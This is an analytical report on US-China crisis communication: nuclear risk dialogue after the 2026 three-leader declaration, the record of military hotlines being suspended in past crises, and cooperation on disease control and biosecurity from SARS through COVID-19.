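The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued on 19 November has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). In that point, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised to hold talks on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In the preamble, they also committed to maintaining strategic stability. The other three points concern United Nations reform, refined fuel supplies and the powers of the International Criminal Court.

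Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and all five recognised nuclear powers endorsed it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Only the promised dialogue is new. The leaders did not say when it would start or at what level, and did not mention a hotline, launch notifications, warhead limits, verification or testing. They also left out Taiwan and every war then being fought, as Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times.

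Still, Xi had signed a declaration supporting a nuclear dialogue with the United States and Russia, nine months after his ambassador had ruled out negotiating with them. The two positions are compatible because countries can discuss nuclear risk without negotiating limits. The declaration contains no precondition, so in principle an American official could now ask for a meeting and cite Xi's signature if his counterpart brought up Taiwan.

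Xi's separate remarks were also milder than usual. He called for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons, a long-standing Chinese position, but did not repeat that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will engage in arms control, an omission the Arms Control Association noticed. He may have been signalling flexibility, but he was also hosting a summit meant to display harmony, and Mao had restated the demand only five weeks earlier. Trump's account of the 2,000 warheads, given that same morning, suggests that Chinese officials had not dropped the demand in private.

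Xi kept the political conditions but phrased them gently. According to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, he said the three countries should respect one another's sovereignty and territorial integrity and communicate before acting on major sensitive issues. An American official would take both phrases to refer to Taiwan. Xi also called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, which is close to what Stewart had proposed to Sun in 2023.

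A launch notification agreement would be a natural first step, and the European Council on Foreign Relations considers it one of the more feasible options. Russia has such agreements with both the United States and China, but the United States and China have none with each other. China could also set up an office like the nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, which are staffed around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to assure Russia that the heightened readiness of American forces was not aimed at Russia. China has so far rejected calls to commit to new notification agreements.

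Six days after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on the subjects the leaders had discussed and might return to reducing nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026). By early December, none of the three governments had announced a date.

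## Suspension: military channels cut off in a crisis

A hotline or a launch notification agreement would help in an emergency only if Beijing kept using it when relations were at their worst. The existing military channels have a poor record. The two defence ministries signed an agreement on a telephone link in February 2008, four years after the Pentagon formally proposed one. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014) records that an American admiral first used it that May to discuss relief flights after the Sichuan earthquake. When Chinese ships harassed US surveillance ships in March 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not use it. One of his successors tried it in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and Beijing refused the call.

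### Two views of a hotline

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that American officials tend to think of military channels in terms of the Moscow hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis and used dozens of times. On this view, contact matters most when relations are bad, so neither side should withhold it as a punishment. Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, told guests at the Chinese embassy in 2026 that Washington wanted military communication "to endure, regardless of broader strategic dynamics" (Department of War, *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*).

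Chinese officials have more often treated contact as something Washington has to earn. In March 2023, Qin Gang, then foreign minister, said that American talk of "establishing guardrails" simply meant that China should not respond when slandered or attacked (China Daily, 2023). He added that no guardrail would prevent a crash if the United States did not brake. Chen Zhou, a researcher at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, said in 2011 that China's military wanted trust before openness, while Western militaries wanted openness first as a basis for trust.

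Another Chinese suspicion is that American commanders may sail and fly closer to China if they know that a telephone call can settle any accident. Freeman and McFarland's title likens this to a driver who goes faster because he is wearing a seatbelt. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* also finds Chinese defence scholars worried that a way to calm crises could embolden an adversary, though it adds that Beijing sees benefits in hotlines, including a reputation for responsibility.

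The two sides also disagree over vocabulary. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, explains in *Trust but Talk* (Zhou, 2025) that the Chinese term *an quan* can mean safety or security. When American officers want to discuss how far apart ships should keep, their Chinese counterparts reply that the Americans would be safest if they did not come at all.

There is little evidence that hotlines embolden American forces. Zhou cites a Pentagon count of more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of US aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. Beijing had cut off most military talks for more than half of that time, and the American flights continued. The flights might have been more frequent with the channels open, but the United States flew such missions near China long before the two militaries had a hotline.

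An argument about relative strength seems more plausible. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, says that China cannot be as open in building crisis mechanisms as Moscow was, because Washington and Beijing lack the military balance that Washington and Moscow had. A weaker navy may gain from leaving its opponent unsure of its next move, and a frank call would remove some of that uncertainty. But the uncertainty also makes an accident more likely to turn into a fight, which the weaker side would have more reason to fear.

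Zhou thinks the two militaries should use the 2008 link more often. He points out that Washington and Moscow did not trust each other at all and still agreed on many confidence-building measures. Chinese opinion is therefore less uniform than the official statements suggest.

Chinese officers may also leave a call unanswered because they need clearance to respond. Freeman and McFarland point out that a junior official who spoke to the Americans without clearance could face charges of foreign influence. They favour a text line, proposed by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, that would let a duty officer acknowledge a message without having to answer it.

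Neither this problem nor American operations explains everything. Delaney, in the South China Morning Post, quoted Kurt Campbell, Joe Biden's senior official on Asia, urging Beijing to offer Washington the kind of channels it had recently set up with some neighbours. But in August 2023 the Philippines said it could not reach Chinese officials on a maritime hotline for several hours after Chinese coast guard ships used water cannon on its boats.

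China did take an American call in the autumn of 2020, when it badly wanted to know what Washington intended. Beijing had misread a series of US actions as a possible plan to attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea, according to Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022). General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, used the defence link to assure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming.

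### Belgrade and Hainan

In April 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to set up a secure telephone link between them. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Jiang refused to take Clinton's call for several days. They did not speak until 14 May 1999, a week after the bombing. Crowds were besieging the US embassy in Beijing, and the Chinese leadership needed time to agree on a response. Beijing also suspended military contacts and the arms control consultations.

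The United States agreed that year to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building. Clinton and Jiang met in New Zealand in September. Senior defence officials resumed their talks in January 2000, about eight months after the bombing.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan island, where China held its 24 crew for 11 days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, had commanded American forces in the Pacific and knew Chinese officers. In 1997 he had told one of them that he had wished for the officer's telephone number during the Taiwan Strait crisis the year before. Kan writes that after the collision neither the foreign ministry nor the military would answer or return Prueher's calls. According to Freeman and McFarland,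 the foreign ministry responded after 12 hours.

Officials would probably take about twelve hours if they were waiting for instructions. Diplomats then settled the matter with an American letter that Zhou calls the "two sorries", though it was not a formal apology.

This time Washington cut the military contacts. The Defense Department drafted a suspension, the White House objected, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld instead approved contacts case by case. He ruled out visits to China by US ships and aircraft because, he said, "it really wasn't business as usual". The two militaries still met in Guam that September to discuss the collision. They resumed senior defence talks in late 2002, after Jiang had visited George W. Bush in Texas. According to Kan, the Chinese military did not regard the relationship as fully restored until Rumsfeld went to China in October 2005.

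Rumsfeld was following precedent. The first Bush administration had suspended military contacts and arms sales in June 1989, after Chinese troops killed demonstrators in and around Tiananmen Square, and exchanges did not resume until 1993. Chinese ships sailed in RIMPAC, a large naval exercise off Hawaii, in 2014 and 2016. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation because China had put missiles on disputed islands in the South China Sea. Congress then barred further invitations until China met several conditions.

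Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said in 2011 that military contact should be neither a reward nor a punishment. A Chinese officer could fairly reply that Washington has used it as both. American officials can answer that the Chinese navy learns useful skills from taking part in exercises but not from emergency calls. There is no well-known case of the Pentagon refusing a Chinese call in a crisis, though Beijing has seldom tried to make one.

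### Pelosi, the balloon and Li Shangfu

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. Two days later Beijing announced eight measures, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists:

- **Cancelled:** talks between theatre commanders, who run each side's forces in a region; the Defense Policy Coordination Talks; and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 accord on safety at sea and in the air.
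- **Suspended:** cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, on legal assistance in criminal cases, against transnational crime and against narcotics; and talks on climate change.

A defence ministry spokesman called the measures a "necessary warning", China Daily reported. China had "cancelled" the three sets of military talks rather than "suspended" them, but all three eventually took place. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, and counter-narcotics cooperation resumed a year later, but the first of the military talks did not resume until January 2024.

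The ministry did not list any hotline, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, says Beijing suspended one. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Milley were certainly unable to reach their counterparts around the time of the visit. Beijing can close a telephone link without announcing it by not answering. Ministers soon resumed talking, and Austin met Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defence minister, in Cambodia in November 2022, but lower-level talks remained suspended.

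On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. It said the balloon was for spying, and China said it was a civilian airship. Austin asked to speak to Wei immediately afterwards, but China declined (Bertuca 2023, *China declines U.S. request for defense chiefs to speak after balloon incident*). Five days later the Chinese defence ministry said that by using force Washington "did not create the due atmosphere" for dialogue (Mo 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*). Washington had already put off other talks because of the balloon, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing.

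Ely Ratner, an assistant secretary of defense, told senators that the difficulty of reaching China's military was "really dangerous", Fortune (2023) reported. When Beijing refused the call about the balloon, the immediate danger was small because the balloon had no crew and was already in the sea. Unlike in 2020, Beijing did not need to ask what Washington would do next. It also explained its refusal in public, so the refusal cannot have been due to a lack of clearance to take the call. Kimmel thinks the refused call may foreshadow a hotline for AI incidents going unused.

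In March 2023 Beijing replaced Wei with General Li Shangfu. Washington had sanctioned Li in 2018 because the military department he headed had bought Russian fighters and air defence missiles, purchases penalised under a 2017 US law. The sanctions barred him from getting a US visa or using the US financial system, but not from meeting American officials. Austin proposed a meeting at a Singapore conference in June, but Beijing refused while the sanctions stood. The two men shook hands at a dinner there. Biden had said in May that lifting the sanctions was under negotiation, but the State Department then said it had no plans to lift them.

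Beijing's complaint had some merit, since few governments would want their defence minister to negotiate as an equal with a country that had sanctioned him personally. But Beijing knew about the sanctions when it appointed Li. The sanctions also cannot explain why the policy and maritime talks closed, because Li took no part in them and Beijing had cancelled them seven months before he became minister. In July, Li received Henry Kissinger, then a 100-year-old private citizen. Li disappeared from public view in late August. Beijing dismissed him in October, which removed the obstacle without a concession from either side, and the Communist Party later expelled him for bribery.

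### Woodside and the contacts of 2026

On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, near San Francisco, to restore high-level military communication, the policy talks, the maritime meetings and telephone calls between theatre commanders. In its account, China added that this would be "on the basis of equality and respect". The policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the maritime meetings in April, when Austin also spoke to the new defence minister, Dong Jun. In September Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, held a video call with General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command. Zhou describes that call as new, which suggests that the talks between theatre commanders had barely begun when Beijing cancelled them in 2022.

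Some of these channels survived China's halt to nuclear consultations in July 2024. The policy talks took place in Beijing on 14 and 15 September, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024). But in November, only days after Biden and Xi met in Lima, Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos, and his ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

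The defence ministers met again under Trump, in Malaysia, a day after the presidents' talks in South Korea in October 2025. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, said they had agreed to set up military channels, though Hürriyet Daily News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China* noted that such channels had existed for years. Officials held the next policy talks in Washington on 15 and 16 December, the same week the administration approved its $11 billion arms package for Taiwan. Beijing had suspended military exchanges after arms sales in October 2008 and January 2010, but this time the maritime talks went ahead in May 2026.

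Those talks took place in Hawaii two weeks after Hegseth accompanied Trump to Beijing, the first Pentagon chief to make the trip with a president, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). The Chinese statement after the talks still denounced American "close-in reconnaissance". ARY News' *Pentagon chief says US seeks 'stable equilibrium' with China in Asia* (2026) reported that Dong also stayed away from the Singapore conference for a second year.

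In September the presidents agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). UA.News reports that Beijing described the aim as completing preparations for a memorandum. A working group discussed it further in Washington on 2 and 3 November, with the Pentagon's principal director for China leading one side and a senior colonel the other. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. The group first met in 2020, according to Zhou, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) counts the November meeting as only its fourth.

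The Shanghai talks ran from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the Shenzhen summit. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing for a Diplomatic* (2026) reported in November that Hegseth and Paparo might also visit China, but neither government had confirmed this at the time.

Smith described the military relationship as stronger than it had been in years. The schedule of meetings supports that view, but no comparable crisis has tested the new arrangements. Chinese statements also described the Hawaii and Shanghai meetings as carrying out what the two presidents had agreed, which would give Beijing a reason to stop such meetings if the presidents fell out.

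### Which levels closed and who reopened them

| Crisis | Who cut contact | Military channels closed | When they resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade bombing, May 1999 | Beijing | Military exchanges | January 2000, after about 8 months |
| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | Washington | Most military exchanges | Senior talks in late 2002, after about a year and a half |
| Pelosi visit, August 2022 | Beijing | Policy, maritime and theatre commanders' talks | January to September 2024, after 17 to 25 months |
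| Balloon and Li sanctions, 2023 | Beijing | Calls and meetings between defence ministers | April 2024, after 14 months |

Beijing mostly cut contact between defence officials and officers, and kept contact open between the presidents and their envoys. While the military talks were suspended in 2023, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi in Vienna in May and in Malta in September, which helped prepare the Woodside summit. The Chinese military objected to American military operations and stopped talking to the people who ran them. Rank explains only part of the pattern, because Beijing refused calls from Austin, a cabinet member, while lower-ranking American diplomats could still meet their Chinese counterparts.

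In 1999, 2002 and 2023 the military talks resumed within months of a meeting between the presidents. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the meetings restarted the talks, since the presidents meet about once a year and almost any resumption would follow a meeting sooner or later. The Bali meeting of 2022 revived climate talks but not the military ones, so a summit was evidently not enough by itself. In 2010 Beijing reopened military contacts before a summit, attending a maritime meeting in October and receiving Gates the following January, days before Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington. Still, none of these cases shows defence officials ending a general suspension without a political decision from above.

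Freeman and McFarland suggest copying the ambassadors' talks that Washington and Beijing began in the 1950s, when neither recognised the other. The talks may often have been little more than shouting matches, but they are credited with reducing the risk of war at several points. In December 1957 Washington replaced its ambassador with a more junior diplomat, and Beijing refused to continue over the difference in rank. Beijing returned to the talks in September 1958, while its artillery was shelling the Taiwanese-held island of Quemoy and American warships were escorting supply convoys towards it.

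## Technical cooperation: disease control and biosecurity

Health officials are supposed to be less exposed to politics than soldiers or diplomats. Both countries want to stop dangerous influenza viruses, and few of the scientists who study them have a say over Taiwan or tariffs. If these conditions are enough, the scientists' joint work should survive disputes over other issues without deliberate protection.

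Disease-control cooperation largely continued through other disputes for about ten years. The two countries' disease-control agencies kept working together when Beijing suspended military exchanges in 2008 and 2010 and the cyber working group in 2014. Beijing also left health off its list of countermeasures after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, but by then the two countries had much less health cooperation to suspend.

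### What the agencies built after SARS

In the winter of 2002–03, officials in Guangdong province hid a new and often fatal lung disease, SARS, from the central government. According to Seligsohn's *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*, the World Health Organization (WHO) heard of it from an unofficial source on 10 February 2003. Chinese officials replied that the outbreak was under control. A WHO team arrived in China on 23 February but did not reach Guangzhou, the provincial capital, until 4 March. SARS killed almost 800 people worldwide.

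The two countries' scientists already knew each other. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began exploring joint influenza work with China in 1978, before the governments had diplomatic relations. After a formal agreement in 1989, Chinese laboratories sent the CDC hundreds of virus samples a year. In 2004, the CDC's influenza specialists and their Chinese counterparts signed a larger agreement.

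A broader programme on new infections began with a discussion between Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao, according to Infection Control Today's *HHS and People's Republic of China Partner to Combat Infectious Diseases* (2005). The two countries' health ministers then signed a memorandum, which the US health department, HHS (2005), announced that November. In its first newsletter, the China-US Collaborative Program on Emerging and Re-emerging Infectious Diseases (2007) dated the start of work to September 2006, almost a year after the signing. Presidential backing may have persuaded two large bureaucracies to set up the programme, but it did not make the process quick.

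The programme placed American specialists in Beijing alongside counterparts at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC). In an April 2014 fact sheet, CDC listed joint work on severe respiratory infections, food poisoning and infections that patients catch in hospital. American advisers also helped run a two-year course for field epidemiologists, who learn to trace outbreaks by investigating real ones. According to CDC, 248 people had graduated from the course by July 2017, after carrying out more than 2,000 investigations during their training.

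The influenza work is the best documented part of this cooperation. Shu, Song and colleagues (2019), in *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration*, report that 15 staff of China's national influenza centre trained in Atlanta between 2004 and 2014, some for up to 18 months. The centre then gave lectures to 2,320 people from local laboratories and hospitals, and practical training to 450. Chinese laboratories processed about 38,000 specimens in 2006 and 455,000 in 2014. In 2010 the WHO made the national centre one of its six collaborating centres for influenza, which analyse viruses from many countries and advise on vaccines. Many of the article's authors worked for the two agencies and were judging their own programme, but the WHO's decision provides some outside confirmation.

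The United States also shared information with China when a new H1N1 influenza spread from North America in 2009. CDC sent the virus's genetic sequence to the Chinese centre, which used it to make test kits for laboratories across China. The agencies' directors and experts held regular conference calls. Both sides benefited, because China could test its population sooner and CDC got better information about where the virus was spreading.

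China paid for most of the expansion. Its government spent the equivalent of $46 million enlarging the influenza network in 2009 alone. CDC gave Chinese institutions $15 million over the seven fiscal years from 2015 to 2021, or about $2 million a year, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Research* (2022). That figure overstates the money going to the Chinese government because it includes an award to the University of Hong Kong. China CDC received only $4.9 million from all American agencies, so the university must have received at least $10 million of CDC's $15 million. A separate American HIV programme in China had a larger budget, which peaked at about $10 million in 2009.

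During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the two countries worked together for the first time on a health emergency outside their borders. The Chinese health workers who went to the region included 24 graduates or students of the epidemiology course. *CDC Support for Global Public Health Emergency Management* describes how Chinese fellows had spent a year at CDC, starting in 2011, learning how it manages emergencies. The two agencies then helped set up the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), which opened in January 2017. But by 2020 American officials were objecting to China's plan to build the Africa CDC headquarters, saying that Beijing might use the building to collect African health data.

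### Why the American office shrank

CDC published the size of its China office in fact sheets of April 2014, July 2017, December 2019 (CDC) and January 2022 (CDC (2022)).

| CDC staff in China | Americans | Local employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 8 | 41 | 49 |
| July 2017 | 8 | 39 | 47 |
| December 2019 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| January 2022 | 5 | 12 | 17 |

CDC may have made most of its staff cuts in China in a single year. Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* reported that most of them occurred in the two years before the pandemic. But Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, found that CDC still listed 47 people in March 2019. If that figure was up to date, CDC cut 33 of its 47 posts within nine months.

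Budgets seem to explain the cuts better than the trade war, which was under way at the same time. Nobody has produced evidence that Washington cut the staff to put pressure on Beijing. CDC had paid for its outbreak-detection work in China partly from about $600 million that Congress gave it after the Ebola epidemic for work around the world. In January 2018 a senior CDC official told staff that the programme would shrink to ten countries, excluding China. The money ran out in 2019, and the White House did not ask Congress to replace it. The HIV programme in China also closed, with the loss of 11 posts.

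One of the posts CDC abolished belonged to Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist who worked inside China CDC and advised the training course. She left in July 2019, during what KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China’s Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*, a summary of a Reuters report, calls a bitter trade dispute. CDC also gave a professional reason for not keeping a resident adviser, telling Reuters that China had "excellent technical capability" (*Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*). That is a plausible reason to stop teaching, but a resident adviser also picks up information from colleagues, which is still needed however well trained they are.

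The memorandum of 2005 had meanwhile lapsed. The two governments had renewed it regularly until 2017, when they could not agree on new terms.

### H7N9 in 2013 and 2018

H7N9 is a bird flu that seldom infects people but has killed about 40 per cent of those who caught it (Fleishman 2018, *China Has Been Withholding Bird Flu Samples for a Year*). China reported the first human case to the WHO on 31 March 2013, within a week of its national laboratory receiving the specimen. Chinese scientists put the virus's genetic sequence in an international database the same day, and CDC had a live sample by 11 April. A week later, a team of Chinese and foreign experts, including Americans, began a joint mission to Beijing and Shanghai. Two CDC epidemiologists helped to analyse the Chinese data, and two Chinese scientists spent three months in Atlanta studying the virus. Hospitals were slower than the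 national laboratory, since the first known patient had fallen ill in February, but the overall response was much better than China's response to SARS.

By August 2018 that exchange had broken down. Federal health officials said China had withheld H7N9 samples from the United States for over a year despite persistent requests (Baumgaertner 2018, *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus*). The samples came from a wave of 766 cases, almost all in China. Laboratories can build a virus's genes from its genetic sequence, so a sequence can replace a sample for some purposes, but they need real viruses to check how well a vaccine works against circulating strains.

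The trade war probably wasn't the original reason China withheld the samples. If China had withheld them for over a year by late August 2018, it began before September 2017, and Washington imposed its first broad tariffs on Chinese goods in July 2018. The trade war could have made Chinese officials less willing to release the samples after that, but it cannot explain the first ten months or so. Many readers of Baumgaertner's story took trade as the explanation, though Baumgaertner reported it as scientists' worry about what might happen next.

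Paperwork accounts for some of the delay. WHO rules require countries to send such samples to designated laboratories "in a timely manner". But a transfer needs a licensed carrier and approval from several agencies, and normally takes several months, according to an American health official cited in the University of Toledo's *China has not provided samples of the dangerous virus, H7N9* (2018). China had also joined the Nagoya Protocol in 2016, an agreement that lets countries claim a share of the benefits from their genetic resources, and some governments apply it to viruses. China's stricter laws on human genetic material and on biosecurity came later, in 2019 and 2021. Ordinary procedure cannot explain the whole delay, because in 2013 Chinese officials got a sample to Atlanta in less than two weeks.

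Scientific rivalry fits the timing better. By 2017 China's laboratory had the same WHO status as the one in Atlanta and could do most of the analysis itself. Chinese researchers also had a grievance from 2013, when some of them learned that foreign groups were about to publish work based on their H7N9 sequences without giving them proper credit. A laboratory that sends a sample abroad may be helping a competitor publish a paper or develop a vaccine. Sharing samples also became less urgent after China began vaccinating poultry against H7N9 in September 2017 and human cases almost disappeared.

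The most likely reason is that Chinese officials had less to gain from sending the samples and no longer had a bilateral agreement covering their exchange. This is a guess, since Beijing gave no detailed explanation. It would help to know whether the WHO's influenza laboratories in London, Tokyo and Melbourne got samples from the same wave. If they did, Beijing was singling out the United States; otherwise, the cause was probably a general rule or reluctance about sending samples abroad.

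CDC's Beijing office was fully staffed while China was withholding the samples. The Americans there could ask for the samples every week, but neither they nor, apparently, the Chinese scientists they worked with had the power to release them.

### What the missing staff could have done about COVID-19

In the 2020 election campaign, Joe Biden claimed that Donald Trump had brought home the people who might have given early warning of COVID-19. Greenberg rated the claim half true. The part of the office that dealt with new outbreaks had gone from four Americans to none, though three Americans remained in other jobs. Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, thought the missing staff might have learned something sooner.

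American advisers in Beijing would not have had long to learn of the outbreak. Doctors in Wuhan began to raise the alarm in the last days of December 2019. George Gao, the director of China CDC, reportedly found out on 30 December from notices circulating online. If so, an American adviser at his agency would probably not have known before he did, unless a former student in Wuhan had telephoned her. The US CDC's smaller Beijing office did not prevent Gao from speaking to its director, Robert Redfield, on 3 or 4 January (the two governments give different dates).

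Access to Wuhan was the larger problem. Redfield offered to send a team in the first week of January, and the health secretary, Alex Azar, repeated the offer, but Beijing did not accept. Gao could tell Redfield what he knew, but he did not control the release of data. On 3 January China's National Health Commission, which outranks China CDC, ordered laboratories to stop publishing about the disease without permission and to hand over or destroy their samples. A Shanghai team published the genome without permission on 11 January, and the authorities closed its laboratory the next day for "rectification".

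Trump and Xi discussed the outbreak by telephone on 7 February (China Focus (2020)). Nine days later two American government scientists, one from CDC and one from the National Institutes of Health, joined a WHO mission to China. Xi had already agreed to receive international experts when he met the WHO's director-general on 28 January, so the Americans were admitted mainly because they were part of the WHO mission, though the call may have helped.

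Seligsohn's account of earlier outbreaks suggests why. She argues that investigating an outbreak raises far more sovereignty concerns than training laboratory staff does, and that Beijing can grant a WHO request more easily than an American one. Working through the WHO has limits, however. After a bird flu killed people in Hong Kong in 1997, CDC staff joined a WHO visit to southern China, but the authorities closed the live-bird markets before the team arrived and showed it a video of a modern farm. One of Seligsohn's sources called the visit a "complete whitewash".

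### How the origins dispute changed the subject

In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". The two presidents spoke again on 27 March, Beijing time, and both governments were briefly more polite. In April Trump halted American payments to the WHO, accusing it of helping China hide the outbreak. Ten days later the National Institutes of Health ended a grant that had partly funded bat virus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

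The grant mattered because some American officials suspected that the virus had escaped from that institute. GAO's *Federal Research* (2023) traced just over $2 million in American research money that passed through other recipients to three Chinese institutions, including the Wuhan institute, from 2014 to 2021. The sums were small, but the grant gave Congress a reason to treat joint research as part of the problem.

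A WHO-convened team visited Wuhan in early 2021 and, with its Chinese co-authors, judged a laboratory accident an "extremely unlikely" origin of the virus. The United States and 13 other governments complained that the team had not had full access to data and samples. That July, the WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of Wuhan's laboratories, but China rejected it. American intelligence agencies never agreed on the virus's origin. In April 2025 the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin, and the Chinese government published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared first in the United States.

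This dispute ended American hopes of investigating the outbreak's origins in Wuhan, but it did not end all cooperation. CDC and China CDC have held regular video meetings since the spring of 2020, when the accusations were at their worst. In its 2022 fact sheet, CDC lists the topics as antibody tests, vaccine safety and effectiveness, clusters of cases in China and vaccine hesitancy. These are useful subjects, and officials in either country could discuss them without embarrassing their superiors. The meetings are good evidence that technical staff can keep talking during a political quarrel, but only about matters outside it.

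### Biosecurity and the weapons ban

So far these contacts have concerned public health, which means finding and controlling disease whatever its source. Biosecurity is narrower. American officials usually use the word to mean keeping dangerous organisms away from people who would steal or misuse them, and they use "biosafety" for preventing accidents. In Chinese, one term, *shengwu anquan*, covers both, and China's 2021 law on the subject also covers epidemics, invasive species and the export of human genetic material. American and Chinese officials who agree to discuss "biosecurity" may therefore prepare to discuss different subjects.

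Biological arms control is different again, because it concerns whether a government is itself making weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing or stockpiling them, and both countries belong to it. The convention has no inspectors and no routine way of checking that members comply.

Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a verification system in the 1990s. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected their draft protocol, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The first objection is serious, because a factory can use much the same equipment to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Washington has since preferred voluntary openness and national measures, though it agreed in 2022 to a working group whose subjects include verification.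 In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, with a verification system based on AI, but he gave few details.

China wants to reopen negotiations on a binding protocol and blames the United States for blocking them. The positions are nearly reversed on nuclear weapons, where Washington asks for verification and Beijing refuses it. Beijing may believe that inspections would suit it better in biology, where it has less need to hide a weaker force. But it also gives up nothing by supporting a protocol while Washington is certain to object. Beijing would not let the WHO audit laboratories in Wuhan in 2021, so it might find treaty inspectors hard to accept. Washington could test Beijing's sincerity by agreeing to negotiate, though it would then have to decide how many foreign inspectors to allow into its own laboratories.

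The two governments also accuse each other over biological weapons. In its annual compliance reports, the State Department has questioned whether China ever eliminated the biological weapons programme that Washington believes it had. China denies having had one and demands explanations about the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and American-funded laboratories in Ukraine.

These disputes mostly come up in multilateral meetings in Geneva. China says the single round of bilateral arms control consultations in November 2023 also covered the biological weapons ban. The Shenzhen declaration contained no promise of talks on disease or biological weapons.

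### The science agreement and the contacts of 2025 and 2026

Much of the health cooperation developed under the science and technology agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in January 1979. It was the first agreement after the two countries established diplomatic relations, and research on new infectious diseases received as much attention as any health topic under it, according to *The Rise and Fall of the US-China Health Relationship* (2021). The agreement sets common terms, such as who owns the results of research, so that agencies do not have to negotiate them for every project. It does not fund research or require anyone to do it.

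For decades the two governments renewed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement about every five years. From 2023 they agreed only to two six-month extensions, because many in Congress thought the agreement helped China acquire American technology, and it lapsed in August 2024. On 13 December 2024 they signed a five-year version, backdated to August. It covers only basic research between government bodies and excludes critical and emerging technologies. It also adds terms on researchers' safety and on each side's access to data, in response to American complaints that Chinese partners did not share results.

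Disease surveillance should fit within these limits, but vaccine design may not. The US government classes parts of biotechnology as critical technologies, so officials will have to decide whether a joint project on a universal influenza vaccine, for example, counts as basic research, and cautious officials can avoid that decision by not proposing the project.

The narrower agreement still provides a legal basis for cooperation, but both governments restrict scientific exchange. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China from its controlled databases of human genetic and health information. In May Trump ordered an end to federal funding in China for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. China requires foreigners to get government approval before using Chinese genetic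 material. Each government is protecting what it regards as a security interest in the research itself, so these restrictions are not linkage.

CDC still has an office in Beijing. Its fact sheet *China*, dated 19 March 2026, describes work with China CDC on influenza, tuberculosis, training, and detecting animal diseases that may be spreading to people in high-risk areas. The two agencies have also discussed mpox and measles in video meetings. An undated CDC page describes a workshop in Beijing where CDC's country director, Will Schluter, and his staff joined more than 100 mentors from the epidemiology course. Working-level health contact has therefore outlasted the pandemic, two changes of American president and another tariff war. CDC does not mention laboratory security or the weapons ban in its account of this work.

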